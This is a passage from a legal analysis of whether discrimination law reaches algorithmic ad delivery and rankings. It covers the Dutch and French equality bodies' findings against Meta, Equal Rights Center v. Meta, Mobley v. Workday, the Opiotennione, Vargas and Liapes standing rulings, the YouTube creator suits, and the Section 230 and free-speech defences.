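Title VII forbids employers to reject or dismiss people because of race or sex. A second clause forbids them to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in any way that would deprive "or tend to deprive" a person of job opportunities because of a protected trait. The Supreme Court based *Griggs* on this clause, and its wording fits a ranking well. An employer that sorts several hundred applicants by score has classified them, and a low place tends to deprive a candidate of the job even if the recruiter could have scrolled down to them.

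American courts have also ruled on how employers spread news of vacancies. In *United States v. Georgia Power* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a company with a mostly white workforce discriminated by recruiting largely by word of mouth. Black workers were free to apply, but the practice cut them off from information about openings. In 1991 a different appeals court excused a Chicago employer that had passively relied on its workers to spread the word. A platform would struggle to use that defence, because its auction picks who sees every ad.

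Also in 1973, the Supreme Court decided a case even closer to a results page. The *Pittsburgh Press* printed job ads in separate columns for men and women, and a city commission ordered it to stop. Women could still read the men's column, so the layout did not close any job to them, but the Court upheld the order. However, the newspaper had placed each ad in the column the advertiser wanted, whereas the sawmill in the auction example never asked for women not to see its ad.

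The Fair Housing Act is broader. It forbids landlords and sellers to refuse someone a home on a protected ground, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" it. Courts have applied these words to estate agents who steer Black buyers towards Black neighbourhoods and white buyers towards white ones. Such an agent turns nobody away and may show each buyer plenty of houses. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied partly on the same phrase when it confirmed that the Act covers disparate impact.

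Another clause forbids falsely telling a person, because of race, that a home is unavailable. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black tester that it had no apartments and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she had never meant to rent, because the Act gave her a right to truthful information about housing. But she had asked for that information, and in *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* (2025) a federal appeals court ruled that not being shown housing ads did not by itself give a woman the right to sue. The Justice Department sued Meta under the Act in 2022 over how it delivered housing ads, but Meta settled at once and no judge ruled on the theory.

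For years many federal courts would have dismissed a claim like the sawmill one as too trivial. They let an employee sue over a job transfer, for example, only if it had done significant harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Jatonya Muldrow was a police sergeant in an intelligence unit until a new commander transferred her and gave her post to a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular weekday schedule and an unmarked car that she could take home. The lower courts held that this harm was not significant enough. The Court held that she had to show only "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of her employment, because Title VII does not say that the harm must be significant.

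Muldrow already had a job and claimed that her commander had acted because of her sex, so the ruling does not settle what an applicant must show or what counts as harm in a disparate impact case. But it makes it harder for a defendant to argue that a disadvantage falls outside the Act just because it is small.

### The Dutch opinion on Facebook's job ads

EU law requires every member state to have a public body that promotes equal treatment. The Dutch body is the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which also rules on complaints. On 18 February 2025 it issued opinion 2025-17, on how Facebook shows job ads.

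The complaint came from Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation. Global Witness had paid Facebook to run ads for real vacancies, using neutral words and pictures, and Facebook had shown the mechanics' jobs mostly to men and the preschool teachers' jobs mostly to women. According to a CNN story carried by KVIA, Global Witness found similar patterns in six countries, and its findings led to four complaints in the Netherlands and France. The two groups asked the Institute to find that Meta Ireland, which is responsible for Facebook's ads in Europe, discriminated by sex and by age when it showed job ads to Dutch users.

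Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, but the Institute judged Meta Ireland under Dutch equal treatment legislation for a service it offers to users in the Netherlands. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* quotes Meta's public answer that advertisers may not target job ads by gender. That rule does not address the complaint, which concerned who Facebook then showed the ads to, after Global Witness had placed them without choosing an audience by sex.

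According to a summary by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented both groups, the Institute first held that the law applied because offering job ads on Facebook is a "service" under the equal treatment legislation. Meta Ireland provides that service and so may not discriminate by sex in providing it. This solves the problem that nobody refused the user anything, because she is already Meta's customer and gets less of the service it provides. Whether the employer would have hired her does not matter.

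The Institute accepted that the Global Witness research established a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to refute and did not. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that gender can be among the data the algorithm uses, and did not refute the point that this could promote stereotyping. The algorithm learns from users' clicks, so a skewed audience can reinforce itself.

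Because the presumption stood, the two groups had to show only what the algorithm produced, not how it worked. If a court demanded proof of the mechanism, almost every such claim would fail, since only the platform can see inside the auction.

The obvious justification for Meta's system is commercial. Platforms say that advertisers want to reach the people most likely to click. In an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 16 October 2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, replied that a profile built for this purpose does not show who is suited to the job or qualified for it. The Institute called the discrimination prohibited, so it cannot have accepted any justification as sufficient.

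The Institute also held that Meta Ireland has a duty of care. Meta must monitor and investigate how far its algorithm produces stereotyping, and take measures to neutralise it. In the Institute's view, Meta had not shown that it did so. This may be the part of the opinion with the widest reach. The statutory definition of indirect discrimination concerns a rule and its effect, so a company can comply with it by luck. Under a duty to monitor, a platform that has never measured who sees its job ads is at fault whatever effect its algorithm has.

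The exception for media and advertising content in the EU's 2004 directive might have helped Meta. The complainants had a good answer, because their ads were neutral in content and they objected only to who saw them. Job ads also affect access to work, which the Recast Gender Equality Directive covers without any such exception. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that the Institute had also found discrimination in access to employment, and had pointed out that EU data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly.

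The complainants' research suggested that Facebook showed some ads more to certain age groups, and Bannor said that Meta had accepted at the hearing that age is one of the data points in the system, along with interests, location and gender. The Institute nevertheless found no age discrimination. One possible reason is that EU law forbids age discrimination only at work, so classifying the ads as a service, which made the sex claim possible, would not help an age claim. If that is right, the law protects older users less than women against the same system.

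The Institute is not a court, and its opinions are not binding. It cannot fine a company or award damages, though it can ask a court to prohibit unlawful conduct. Some press coverage, including HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, described the outcome as an order, but the opinion did not legally oblige Meta to act. Bannor considers the opinion a precedent and said it was the first time a large technology company in Europe had been held accountable under a country's equal treatment law. In the October 2026 interview, she mentioned no court ruling that has followed it.

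### The French decision and Meta's reply

Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, also complained to the Défenseur des droits, France's independent equality body. They argued that Facebook's ad system breaks French anti-discrimination law, and relied on the same kind of test that had succeeded in the Netherlands.

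The Défenseur agreed with them on 10 October 2025. It found that the system for distributing job offers "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this amounts to indirect discrimination. The translation is from HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

The two halves of that finding are in tension. Treating people differently because of their sex is direct discrimination, whereas indirect discrimination begins with a neutral rule. The Défenseur may have meant only that the system does not apply an explicit rule about men and women. But if sex is one of the data points, as Meta accepted at the Dutch hearing, and if it lowers a woman's chance of seeing an engineering job, a claimant could argue that this is direct discrimination. A finding of direct discrimination would rule out the commercial justification. Zuiderveen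 Borgesius's example of a permitted exception is a women's clothing brand that recruits only women to model in its advertising, which is very different from an ad for a mechanic. Neither equality body found direct discrimination, so the complainants won less on this point than they might have asked for.

The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make sure job ads are not discriminatory, and gave them three months. Meta publicly rejected the decision on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

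Meta was free to do so. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains that the institution's decisions are not binding and that it is not a court. Its power is to investigate and publicize what it finds. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can formally call on it to act by a set date. If the company still does not act, the Défenseur can publish a special report naming it in the government's official journal. The deadline for Meta would have passed in early 2026, and the October 2026 article by Anadolu Ajansı, which covers both countries, describes no later step in France.

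A non-binding decision can still end up before a judge. Of the 268 decisions that the Défenseur issued in 2025, 120 were submissions to courts in other people's cases, and a French woman who sued Meta could ask the Défenseur to submit its analysis in her case. EU directives adopted in 2024 also require member states to give their equality bodies a role in court proceedings, and let each state choose whether its body issues opinions or binding decisions. Meta lost before two specialist bodies in Europe, but no court has yet taken up the question, and courts may not read the law the same way.

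### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

An American judge has considered the question, but only at the first stage of a lawsuit. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., has spent decades testing businesses for discrimination, including whether taxis refuse to stop for Black passengers. On 11 February 2025 it sued Meta in the city's Superior Court over ads for colleges.

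The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. It cites a 2024 academic study that found this pattern, and attributes it to ad delivery, which Meta alone controls. Black users therefore miss information about public colleges and instead get information about for-profit ones, which often charge high fees and whose students are less likely to graduate and leave with the heaviest debts.

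Meta does not ask users to state their race, so much of the complaint concerns what else it knows about them. Users can give their avatar a skin colour and join groups with names such as "Black Professional Men, Inc." Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, registered clicks about students' ethnicity. The Center uses these facts to support two claims. The first is that Meta delivers ads at least partly because of race or proxies for race. The second is that Meta applies a neutral system that disproportionately affects Black users, and this claim can succeed even if the first fails.

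Neither claim rests on federal civil rights law. The Center relied on the D.C. Human Rights Act, which bars businesses that serve the public from denying anyone "full and equal enjoyment" of their services because of race. It brought the claim through the city's consumer protection statute, which lets public interest organisations sue on behalf of consumers.

On 24 July 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* addresses Meta's arguments one at a time.

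Meta first argued that the Center had not identified a specific consumer or class of consumers who could have sued. It also said the complaint contained no facts about how many Black users in the District had received the ads for for-profit colleges, or how many had enrolled and done worse as a result. Judge Williams replied that Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District were a clear enough class, and that the number of people harmed was a question for the merits and did not affect whether the Center could sue. The Center therefore did not need to find a student who had gone to the wrong college because of an ad, just as the Belgian equality body had not needed to find a rejected fitter.

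Meta argued that the Human Rights Act claim belonged under a narrower provision, which forbids publishing an ad that indicates a business will refuse people on a protected ground. None of the college ads did that, so the claim would have failed. Judge Williams held that the provision did not apply, because the Center had complained about who got the ads rather than what they said. The Act's general ban on unequal service covered that complaint. The Act's definition of a public accommodation includes businesses with no physical location in the District and businesses that charge nothing. Under the Center's theory, the service Meta provides to its users is personalised advertising itself.

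The Dutch Institute took the same step under a different statute, apparently independently. If showing ads is the service, a user who receives worse ads because of her race has received a worse service, and she does not have to prove that a college turned her down. The theory could be used in other places with broad public accommodations laws. A California appeals court had already accepted something like it in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), where a woman alleged that Facebook had not shown her insurance ads because of her age and sex. The court held that she could sue under the Unruh Act.

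Meta also argued that the Center had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. The judge answered that a claimant has to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. The Center had done enough at this stage by alleging that Meta's ad delivery algorithm made Black users more likely than others to see certain ads. The judge did not discuss whether Meta had a good business reason for the disparity, although Meta had used the word "unjustified". That defence may well become the main dispute if the case goes further.

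Meta's last argument, the one online companies most often win, was that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shielded it from liability because advertisers wrote the college ads. That 1996 federal statute protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. Judge Williams rejected the argument, following a 2024 ruling by another judge of the same court that the immunity covers only harm that originates in particular third-party content. The harm in this case came from the steering. In footnote four of the order, the judge held that the immunity does not apply merely because there would have been nothing to steer without the ads.

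The Center also made a claim that does not depend on discrimination law. Meta tells users that it shows them the ads most relevant and valuable to them. The Center argued that this statement is misleading if race partly determines which college ads users see. The judge let this claim go ahead too, noting that the consumer statute does not require the Center to prove that the statement misled anyone.

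The ruling is a trial court order, so it does not bind other judges. At this stage Judge Williams had to assume that the Center's allegations were true, and she did not find that Meta discriminates. She ordered Meta to file its answer by 14 August 2025, so the case could proceed to the exchange of evidence. The order is still useful as a reply to the claim that nobody could bring such a case, because the lawsuit survived objections about standing, the scope of the statute, causation and immunity.

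### Job ads, job rankings and who is liable

An American claim about job ads faces an additional obstacle. Meta is not the employer of the people who see the ads, so Title VII may not bind it. Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of women drivers, nevertheless filed a charge with the EEOC on 1 December 2022, alleging that Meta systematically discriminates by sex and age in advertising jobs on Facebook. Employment agencies are in some ways the most natural target, because the statute forbids them to "fail or refuse to refer" someone for a job on a protected ground. An agency that leaves women off its lists breaks this rule even if it never tells them. But it is difficult to show that a social network is an employment agency.

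The same problem arises for ranked parties, whom the Meta cases do not protect. Little European authority covers them apart from the Dutch Institute's 2023 opinion on Breeze, a dating app whose algorithm disadvantaged some users. In the US, the leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco.

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and got none of them. Once, he applied shortly before one in the morning and was rejected within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied the software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

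Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him try again, and in July 2024 she allowed part of his case to proceed. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes also cover an employer's agents, and she found it plausible that Workday was one. Employers had allegedly delegated to its software the task of rejecting some applicants and moving others forward, which personnel departments used to do themselves. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates by the employer's own criteria would not be an agent. She thought it made no difference that software did the screening, since distinguishing between human and automated decisions could deprive discrimination law of much of its force. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting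 Mobley that April, before the federal government turned against disparate impact.

Without the agency theory, the employer could avoid liability by saying it never saw the candidate ranked 140th, and the vendor could avoid it by saying it never hired anyone. If the vendor is the employer's agent, the candidate can sue the vendor for ranking her there.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of people aged forty or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its system had not recommended to the employer. The group could be enormous, since Workday had said in a filing that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Workday objected that these people had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs. Judge Lin thought they shared the main question, whether the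 recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants, and a common injury, having to compete on unequal terms regardless of who would have got the job.

The group claim in Mobley v. Workday is close to a claim about exposure. An applicant has to show that the system put people like her further back, not that she was the best candidate or that the recruiter would have picked her from a higher place. In July 2025 the judge extended the group to include applicants whom a second set of tools, HiredScore, had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Ranking is therefore part of the lawsuit, although Mobley's own complaint is about outright rejections.

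The age claim is also vulnerable on appeal, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets existing employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Those rulings do not bind the court in San Francisco. The May 2025 order was preliminary. It let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants that they could join, and left Workday free to ask the judge to break up the group once both sides had exchanged evidence.

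## The case that discrimination law does not reach attention as such

Some American judges and lawyers conclude that discrimination law has little to offer the woman who never saw the sawmill's ad because, unlike Derek Mobley, who applied for jobs and was rejected, she cannot point to something that happened to her. In their view, the law protects identifiable people against worse treatment, on a short list of grounds and in certain fields, and gives nobody a right to a share of attention. A ranking leaves most people with little attention whatever its designers do, and the people at the bottom are mostly there because of popularity, price or luck. Defendants in the United States can also rely on free speech, on Section 230's immunity for online services, and on a federal government that has turned against disparate impact.

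### No injury, no lawsuit

To have standing in an American federal court, a plaintiff must show that she suffered a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling could remedy it. In the Fourth Circuit's *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), a woman who had missed some housing ads on Facebook could not show such an injury.

Neuhtah Opiotennione was 55 and wanted to rent a home in or around Washington, D.C., in 2018 and early 2019. Several property companies advertised flats there on Facebook but limited the ads to users aged 50 or under. The ads consisted of a picture, a short description and a link, and did not mention age. Opiotennione never saw them, found nothing suitable and bought a home in 2019. When she learned of the age limit on the ads, she sued the companies. She said she would have clicked on the ads and applied for some of the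 flats, and that the companies would have accepted her.

A trial judge dismissed the case, and on 4 March 2025 three appeals judges unanimously upheld the dismissal. Millions of other people, including many under 50, had not seen the ads either, so Opiotennione argued that the companies had denied her the same chance of seeing them that younger people had. The court answered that an unequal chance is not in itself an injury, because otherwise anyone outside the target audience could sue. In the precedents she cited, the plaintiffs had lost something more, such as part of their Social Security benefits or the opportunity to compete for city contracts.

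This part of the ruling is the most awkward for fairness of exposure, because exposure is a kind of chance. Suppose an advertiser selects an audience of 500,000 people and pays for 50,000 views, each by a different person. The average member of the audience has a one in ten chance of seeing the ad, and a person outside it has none. A computer scientist would measure the second person's exposure as zero and count that as a loss. The Fourth Circuit saw a loss she shared with everybody over 50, which did not single her out.

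The judges also doubted that age had made any difference to what she saw. The companies had aimed the ads at people interested in pets, luxury goods or the property site Zillow, among other things, and Facebook's algorithm then picked the viewers. Opiotennione could only guess that it would have picked her. The ads linked to websites that were open to anyone, and she had not looked for the apartments through Google, apartment search engines or Facebook's own search. The court contrasted her with the tester in *Havens*, who had asked about apartments and been lied to.

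The point about websites is persuasive for housing, since anyone who wants a flat knows to look for one, but it is less persuasive for the sawmill. A woman who has never considered sawmill work has no reason to search for it, and advertisers pay for ads because they reach people who weren't searching. The doubt about age matters less if the plaintiff sues the platform, because Facebook applied the age limit and chose the viewers.

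The ruling is a smaller obstacle for ranked parties. The candidate ranked 140th put her profile on the platform to be found, so she asked for something in a way that Opiotennione did not.

### Why two other courts let similar claims through

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, spent months looking for a home. Her searches on Facebook's Marketplace turned up no ads for housing in Manhattan. In early 2019, she and a white friend ran the same search side by side. The friend got more ads, for places Vargas would have preferred. In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was enough for standing. The trial judge had faulted Vargas for not naming the ads she had missed, but the majority replied that her whole complaint was that Facebook had hidden them.

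Judge John Owens dissented because Vargas had not said whether her friend's extra results were marked "Sponsored". Facebook puts that label on paid ads, and only those ads used the tools she objected to. Perhaps there was no suitable housing on Facebook. The majority left this question for a later stage, when Vargas would lose if she could not show that she had missed a paid ad. The Supreme Court denied Meta's petition in February 2024, and according to Law360's *Vargas et al v. Facebook, Inc*, the case appeared to be heading for the exchange of evidence. The appeals ruling is unpublished and does not bind other courts.

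Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old who wanted life insurance but had none, went to a state court instead. Facebook had not shown her several ads, and she could explain why for three of them. One went only to people aged 25 to 45, another to men aged 30 to 64, and the third to men aged 30 to 49. In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the California Court of Appeal held that she could sue under the Unruh Civil Rights Act. Facebook suggested that she might have received other ads that were worth more to her, but the court refused to infer this before anyone had produced evidence.

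| | Opiotennione | Vargas | Liapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she sued | Property companies | Facebook | Facebook |
| Ads she missed | Housing | Housing | Insurance |
| What she had done | Scrolled through her feed | Ran the same search as a friend | Used Facebook and wanted insurance |
| Court | Federal | Federal | State |
| Result | No standing | Standing, by 2 to 1 | Standing |

The Fourth Circuit distinguished *Vargas* in a footnote rather than rejecting it. Vargas had searched and received fewer results than her friend, which was the kind of personal denial that Opiotennione lacked. A future plaintiff could run the same small audit on a search page, where two people can type the same words. It would work much less well on a feed, where differences between the users' histories could explain almost any difference in what they see.

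*Liapes* is harder to reconcile with the Fourth Circuit's ruling. Liapes had not run a comparison either, and she could find the insurers' websites herself, as she eventually did. The California judges counted that extra effort as part of the harm, whereas the Fourth Circuit treated a user's ability to search for herself as a reason to find no harm. The courts differed mainly because the Constitution governs standing in federal court, while the Unruh Act, which California courts read broadly, generally lets a user sue if she has dealt with a business and suffered its discrimination. Liapes's lawyers had brought the same claims in a separate federal case, which was dismissed before she filed the complaint that succeeded.

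Opiotennione's choice of court may have mattered as much as her facts. She sued under the D.C. Human Rights Act and the city's consumer protection statute, among other laws. The Equal Rights Center sued under the same two statutes in the city's own court and got past the first stage.

European claimants do not face the American constitutional test, and after *Feryn* they do not always need an identifiable victim. The injury argument is therefore much weaker in the EU, at least where national law lets an equality body or campaign group bring the case.

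### Fields and grounds that EU law leaves out

Europe's gaps lie in the scope of the EU directives, which prohibit discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only at work. Under EU legislation, Opiotennione would have had no claim even if the companies had openly refused her a flat because of her age. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection on these grounds to goods, services and housing, but the proposal needs every government's agreement and has been stuck in the Council for years.

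National law often goes further. The Dutch and German equal treatment statutes, for example, cover some of these grounds outside work. US federal law is not much better for older renters, because the Fair Housing Act does not list age, which is why Opiotennione relied on local law.

The 2004 directive on sex discrimination excludes media and advertising content. A platform can argue that a personalised feed is a publication with a separate edition for each reader, so choosing what appears in it is choosing content. On that reading, the exclusion would cover most of what a feed does.

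The argument is weak for the sawmill's ad, as it was for the ads in the Dutch complaint, because nobody objects to their content. The Court of Justice also tends to read exceptions to equal treatment narrowly. But suppose a news feed shows women fewer articles about investing and more about cookery. A claimant would have to object to the mix of articles, which is very close to what an editor decides, so the exclusion might well defeat her claim. The Dutch Institute's opinion on Meta does not settle that case, because it dealt only with job ads.

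Sellers and creators may also fall outside the employment directives. These cover access to self-employment as well as to jobs, and in *J.K. v TP* (2023) the Court of Justice applied this rule to a freelance video editor who had lost his work for Poland's public broadcaster soon after he and his partner posted a Christmas video promoting tolerance of same-sex couples. But the Court distinguished personal work of this kind from merely supplying goods or services to customers, which the Employment Equality Directive does not cover. A freelance translator whom a platform ranks for assignments may therefore be covered, while a shop selling lamps on a marketplace probably is not. The shop could still argue that the marketplace discriminated in providing it with a service, but only on grounds of race or sex.

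Most people near the bottom of a ranking cannot attribute their position to a protected ground. A shop may rank low because it opened last month and has no reviews, or because its photographs are poor, and a musician may rank low because few people like bagpipe music. By Biega and colleagues' measure, the ranking of software applicants treated the third man unfairly, but discrimination law gives him no claim because he lost attention to two other men for reasons unrelated to a protected ground.

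The usual reply is that apparently neutral ranking criteria can be proxies for protected characteristics. If buyers avoid sellers with foreign-sounding names, those sellers collect fewer reviews, and a rule that favours well-reviewed shops then disadvantages an ethnic group. This would be indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, and the marketplace would have to justify its rule. But this argument helps only people whose low rank is linked to a protected ground, which excludes the bagpiper. A legislator who wants to help him needs a different kind of law, such as the platform rules that require transparency about rankings.

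### The creators who sued YouTube

Two groups of creators did have a protected ground, and both lost their lawsuits. These cases are the closest American test of whether creators can use discrimination law to complain about visibility.

LGBTQ+ video makers brought *Divino v. Google* in August 2019, and Black and Hispanic creators brought *Newman v. Google* in June 2020. Both groups alleged that YouTube's software wrongly tagged their videos for exclusion from Restricted Mode, a setting that schools and parents use to filter out unsuitable material. A tagged video stays on the site but loses part of its audience. The Northern District of California (2022), the federal trial court that heard both cases, listed the harms that the *Divino* plaintiffs alleged, which included lost exposure in the form of fewer viewers, fewer notifications to subscribers and fewer or no recommendations.

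The Black and Hispanic creators first relied on Section 1981, an 1866 federal statute that forbids racial discrimination in contracts and requires proof of intent. Judge Lucy Koh dismissed that claim in 2021. She reasoned that many of the videos were still available and could still earn money, which counted against an intent to discriminate. Her reasoning is quoted in *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation* by Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor who has criticised most lawsuits of this kind. It makes a claim about exposure almost impossible to win on intent, since partial visibility becomes evidence for the defendant. It also assumes that a company with a racial motive would act on it thoroughly, when the company's system could instead quietly rank some people lower.

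By 2023, *Newman v. Google LLC* had become mainly a contract case. YouTube's Community Guidelines promised to apply the rules "to everyone equally", whatever a creator's background. That year, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California held that this promise was enforceable and called it plausible that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race. But he found no facts suggesting that it had done so to these plaintiffs.

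The plaintiffs' main evidence was a chart that compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones attributed to white users. They counted 26 of the 58 as white because large corporations had posted them. One row compared a creator's claim that YouTube was sabotaging him with a tutorial on contacting YouTube's support staff. Another compared three tutorials on making oneself up as Donald Trump, but the plaintiff's included jokes about the Ku Klux Klan. A few comparisons were closer, including two sets of boxing videos and some gory Halloween make-up. The judge still wanted to know how YouTube had treated the same users' other videos, since occasional mistakes would show only that the software was unreliable.

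The timing also hurt the plaintiffs' case, because YouTube added its promise between August and November 2021, after it had restricted the videos. On 17 August 2023 Chhabria dismissed the case for good, after six attempts at a complaint. The *Divino* case had ended the same way on 5 July. By then the plaintiffs had only a contract claim left. Goldman (2023), in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*, reports that the judge would not apply a promise from 2021 to a lawsuit from 2019.

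The law firm behind these cases had previously represented the conservative video maker Prager University, and Goldman points out in *Court Doesn’t Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly* that YouTube cannot discriminate against every group of creators at once. This is a fair criticism of the firm's strategy, because nearly all creators feel that too few people see their work, and that feeling is not evidence of discrimination. But a particular group could still have a valid complaint. A better-designed comparison, with thousands of videos or with matched uploads from accounts that differ only in the creator's apparent race, might have given Chhabria the facts he was asking for.

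### Immunity for what other people post

In September 2022, the judge held that Section 230 barred the LGBTQ+ creators' discrimination claims under the Unruh Act, because YouTube had only decided what to do with videos that other people had made. The court therefore never considered the evidence for those claims. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider after a different appeals court read the immunity more narrowly. She refused in the Northern District of California's *Divino Group LLC et al v. Google LLC et al* (2023), noting that Ninth Circuit precedent protects any decision that comes down to whether to exclude what third parties want to post.

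*Vargas* and *Liapes* reached the opposite result in the same part of the country, within months. Both relied on *Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision about a site that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to match them with flatmates. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to develop the unlawful content and so lost its immunity for it. In *Vargas* the majority applied the same reasoning to Facebook, which had created the audience categories, decided which users belonged in them, and given advertisers menus for excluding whole groups. Facebook objected that its tools were open to all kinds of advertisers and that nobody had to use them unlawfully. The majority rejected this argument, partly because Facebook had promoted the tools to housing advertisers.

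Critics think this stretches *Roommates.com* too far. They argue that the insurers wrote the ads, which were lawful, and that Facebook only chose the readers, which is a normal part of publishing. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, accuses the *Liapes* judges of confusing publishing with retail sales and of ignoring that insurers routinely price life insurance by age and sex. In a letter supporting Facebook's request for further review, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023), a research group that generally opposes broad platform liability, described the ruling as "a boundless theory of liability" that threatened harmless targeting.

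Facebook's own training material suggested that a bridal shop advertise mostly to women, which is an obvious example of harmless targeting. The *Liapes* court ruled more narrowly than its critics imply. The Unruh Act allows a difference in treatment that a strong public policy supports, and Facebook had not offered such a policy. The Act does not accept profit as a justification. A shop may give a discount to anyone who brings a coupon, since any customer can do that, but not to women as such. The bridal shop would still need a better justification than its conversion rate, and neither the court nor the critics explain what that would be.

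A more serious weakness is that these rulings depend on what Facebook did with protected characteristics. The *Vargas* majority relied on menus that Meta has since cut back for housing, jobs and credit. *Liapes* does cover ad delivery, but the complaint alleged that the algorithm itself gave heavy weight to age and gender. A platform that ignored age and gender and predicted clicks from browsing history alone would have a much better argument that its tool was neutral, even if the audience were just as skewed.

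Other courts disagree more about Section 230 immunity. The Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that the immunity covers arranging posts by algorithm because that is a publisher's work. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which the immunity does not cover. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a California federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over investment scams on Meta's services in March 2026 because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads. *9th Circuit Tosses Appeals Of Orders Partly Denying Dismissal* (Mealey's Litigation Report, 2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok that relied on Section 230 in the mass litigation over social media products.

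### Whether a ranking is speech

Platforms can also argue that the First Amendment protects how they rank content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate what users post. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. By that reasoning, a court order requiring YouTube to recommend certain creators more often would interfere with its editorial choices.

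Goldman suggests that *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) strengthens this argument against creators like those in *Divino*. The Supreme Court held that, because of free speech protections, Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings. The creators were relying on the same type of law. But the designer objected to a message and said she would work for gay clients on other projects. A system that marked down every video by a gay creator, whatever its subject, would be acting on the creator's sexual orientation rather than on a message.

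Moody also left open whether the First Amendment protects most ranking systems. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a system that just gives people what it predicts they will like expresses anything. The ad auction looks like such a system, since the sawmill's ad loses the auction for a woman's screen without anyone at Meta having formed a view about women and timber.

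The Ninth Circuit considered this question in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a challenge to a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. The court refused to block the feed rules because whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular algorithm works. It blocked only a provision on displaying "like" counts. The ruling allowed the feed rules to take effect, and EPIC, a privacy organisation that campaigns for such laws, welcomed it in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*.

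*Pittsburgh Press* is an older precedent on job ads. The newspaper defended its separate columns for men's and women's jobs as an editorial choice, but the Supreme Court held that a ban on illegal hiring practices could extend to ads that furthered them. Under that precedent, the speech defence is weak once a claimant has shown that steering the ad is illegal, but the precedent does not help her show it.

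So the speech and immunity defences are strongest against ranked parties who want a platform to promote their work, and weakest against people who aren't shown ads for jobs or homes. The two defences can also conflict. If a company calls its feed its own expression, a court may respond, as the Third Circuit did, that Section 230 protects the company only from liability for other people's expression.

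### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

Claims about exposure often depend on disparate impact, because people outside the company can measure a gap but cannot prove a motive. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end the government's use of disparate impact as far as the law allows. The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to begin repealing rules that rely on the concept. The administration argued that liability for unequal results pushes companies to balance their decisions by race and sex, which is itself discrimination. A platform that wanted equal audiences for every job ad would find it hard to get them without looking at who its users are. But the Supreme Court had already addressed part of this objection in its 2015 housing decision, which held that a claimant must identify the policy that caused a statistical gap, not just show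 that the gap exists.

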